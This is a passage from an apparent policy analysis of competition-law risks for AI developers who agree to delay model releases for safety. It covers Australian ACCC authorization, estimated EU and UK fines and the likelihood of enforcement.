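Australia has the most useful existing procedure. Companies can ask the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) to authorize an agreement that would otherwise break competition law. For an agreement between competitors to limit supply, they must show that the benefit to the public outweighs the harm. The ACCC interprets public benefit broadly, so a lower risk of a biological attack could count even if the companies don't calculate what AI subscribers gain from it.

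The ACCC publishes the application, consults interested parties and normally has six months to decide. It can attach conditions and an expiry date. Authorization protects the companies from private lawsuits as well as from action by the ACCC. Neither an EU guidance letter nor a CMA assurance can protect them from private lawsuits. The ACCC can grant interim authorization, and did so within days for supermarkets in March 2020.

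If the developers applied on June 1, 2027, they could have a decision by December, before the Commission's letter is due. The decision would protect them only under Australian law, but they could send regulators in Brussels and London a public, reasoned decision by an experienced competition authority. Congress could also copy the procedure, particularly the interim approval and the broad public benefit test, which the US export certificate lacks.

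### Maximum and likely fines

A hypothetical developer has $50 billion in worldwide turnover, including $8 billion of related sales in the European Economic Area and $2 billion in the UK. The EU and the UK each cap fines at 10% of worldwide turnover, so the developer could be fined up to $5 billion in each, or $10 billion in total.

The usual methods of calculating fines give much lower figures for a 90-day delay. In the EU, a 15% rate produces $300 million for a quarter of a year, plus an entry fee of $1.2 billion. In the UK, a 20% rate produces $400 million, because the CMA normally counts an infringement of less than a year as a full year.

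| Fine for one developer | EU | UK | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ceiling | $5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Usual method, highest rates | $2.6 billion | $0.6 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Usual method, rates in the example | $1.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Good-faith reliance on an EU guidance letter and a UK exclusion order | Normally none | None | Normally none |

The likely fine is even lower. The Commission reduced the carmakers' fines by 20% because the type of case was new, and the same reduction would lower the EU fine in the example from $1.5 billion to $1.2 billion. The Commission could reduce the fine much further, or impose none, if the developers had published their agreement and asked for guidance. However, the maximum fine can rise, because both authorities base it on turnover in the year before their decision, not the year of the delay. If the developer's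 turnover doubled to $100 billion during a three-year investigation, which is realistic in an industry growing this fast, the maximum would double to $10 billion in each jurisdiction.

### Would foreign authorities pursue a sincere agreement?

A skeptic could reasonably call this preparation excessive. Competition authorities choose their cases, and few officials would want to punish companies for trying to prevent a biological attack. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* describes the Commission's enforcement of Article 101 that year as "very slow", apart from the food delivery case. A 90-day delay would be over before most investigations began, and the Commission's president has praised the idea of slowing down.

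The Commission is more active in AI than this suggests. On June 9, 2026, it ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants while it investigated the company (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). It had opened the case only in December 2025, according to European Interest's *Commission implements interim measures to ensure free access to WhatsApp*. *Reaching tipping point*, by the law firm Hausfeld, notes that the Commission had used such interim measures only once before since gaining the power in 2004, because it has to show a risk of serious and irreparable harm.

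The Meta case is weak evidence about safety agreements because Meta had closed its own platform to competitors, whereas the developers would be holding back their own products for a stated public purpose. Even at this unusual speed, the Commission took about six months, which is too long to stop a 90-day delay. But it can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement ends, or later if it takes formal steps in the meantime. If a delay ended in May 2028, the Commission could fine the developers until at least May 2033, when different commissioners will be in office.

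The skeptic is probably right about public enforcement in Europe against a single short delay that the companies disclose and document well. The argument is much less convincing for repeated delays or for an access-denial agreement. China has political reasons to act against an access-denial agreement, and the Slovak banks case gives the Commission a precedent for doing so. The argument also overlooks private plaintiffs, who can sue even if the authorities choose not to act. Subscribers in California sued six days after Amodei published his essay, before anyone had delayed a model.

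Even a small risk can discourage a company. A 5% chance of the $1.9 billion fine in the example would have an expected cost of $95 million for each developer, excluding any damages. The 5% is a guess, but a general counsel would have to make a similar one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, observes that the possibility of antitrust action may deter developers from cooperating on safety, even if their fears are not well founded. An early request for guidance would cost far less than $95 million in legal fees, and the developers would learn whether the authorities are as sympathetic as the skeptic expects.
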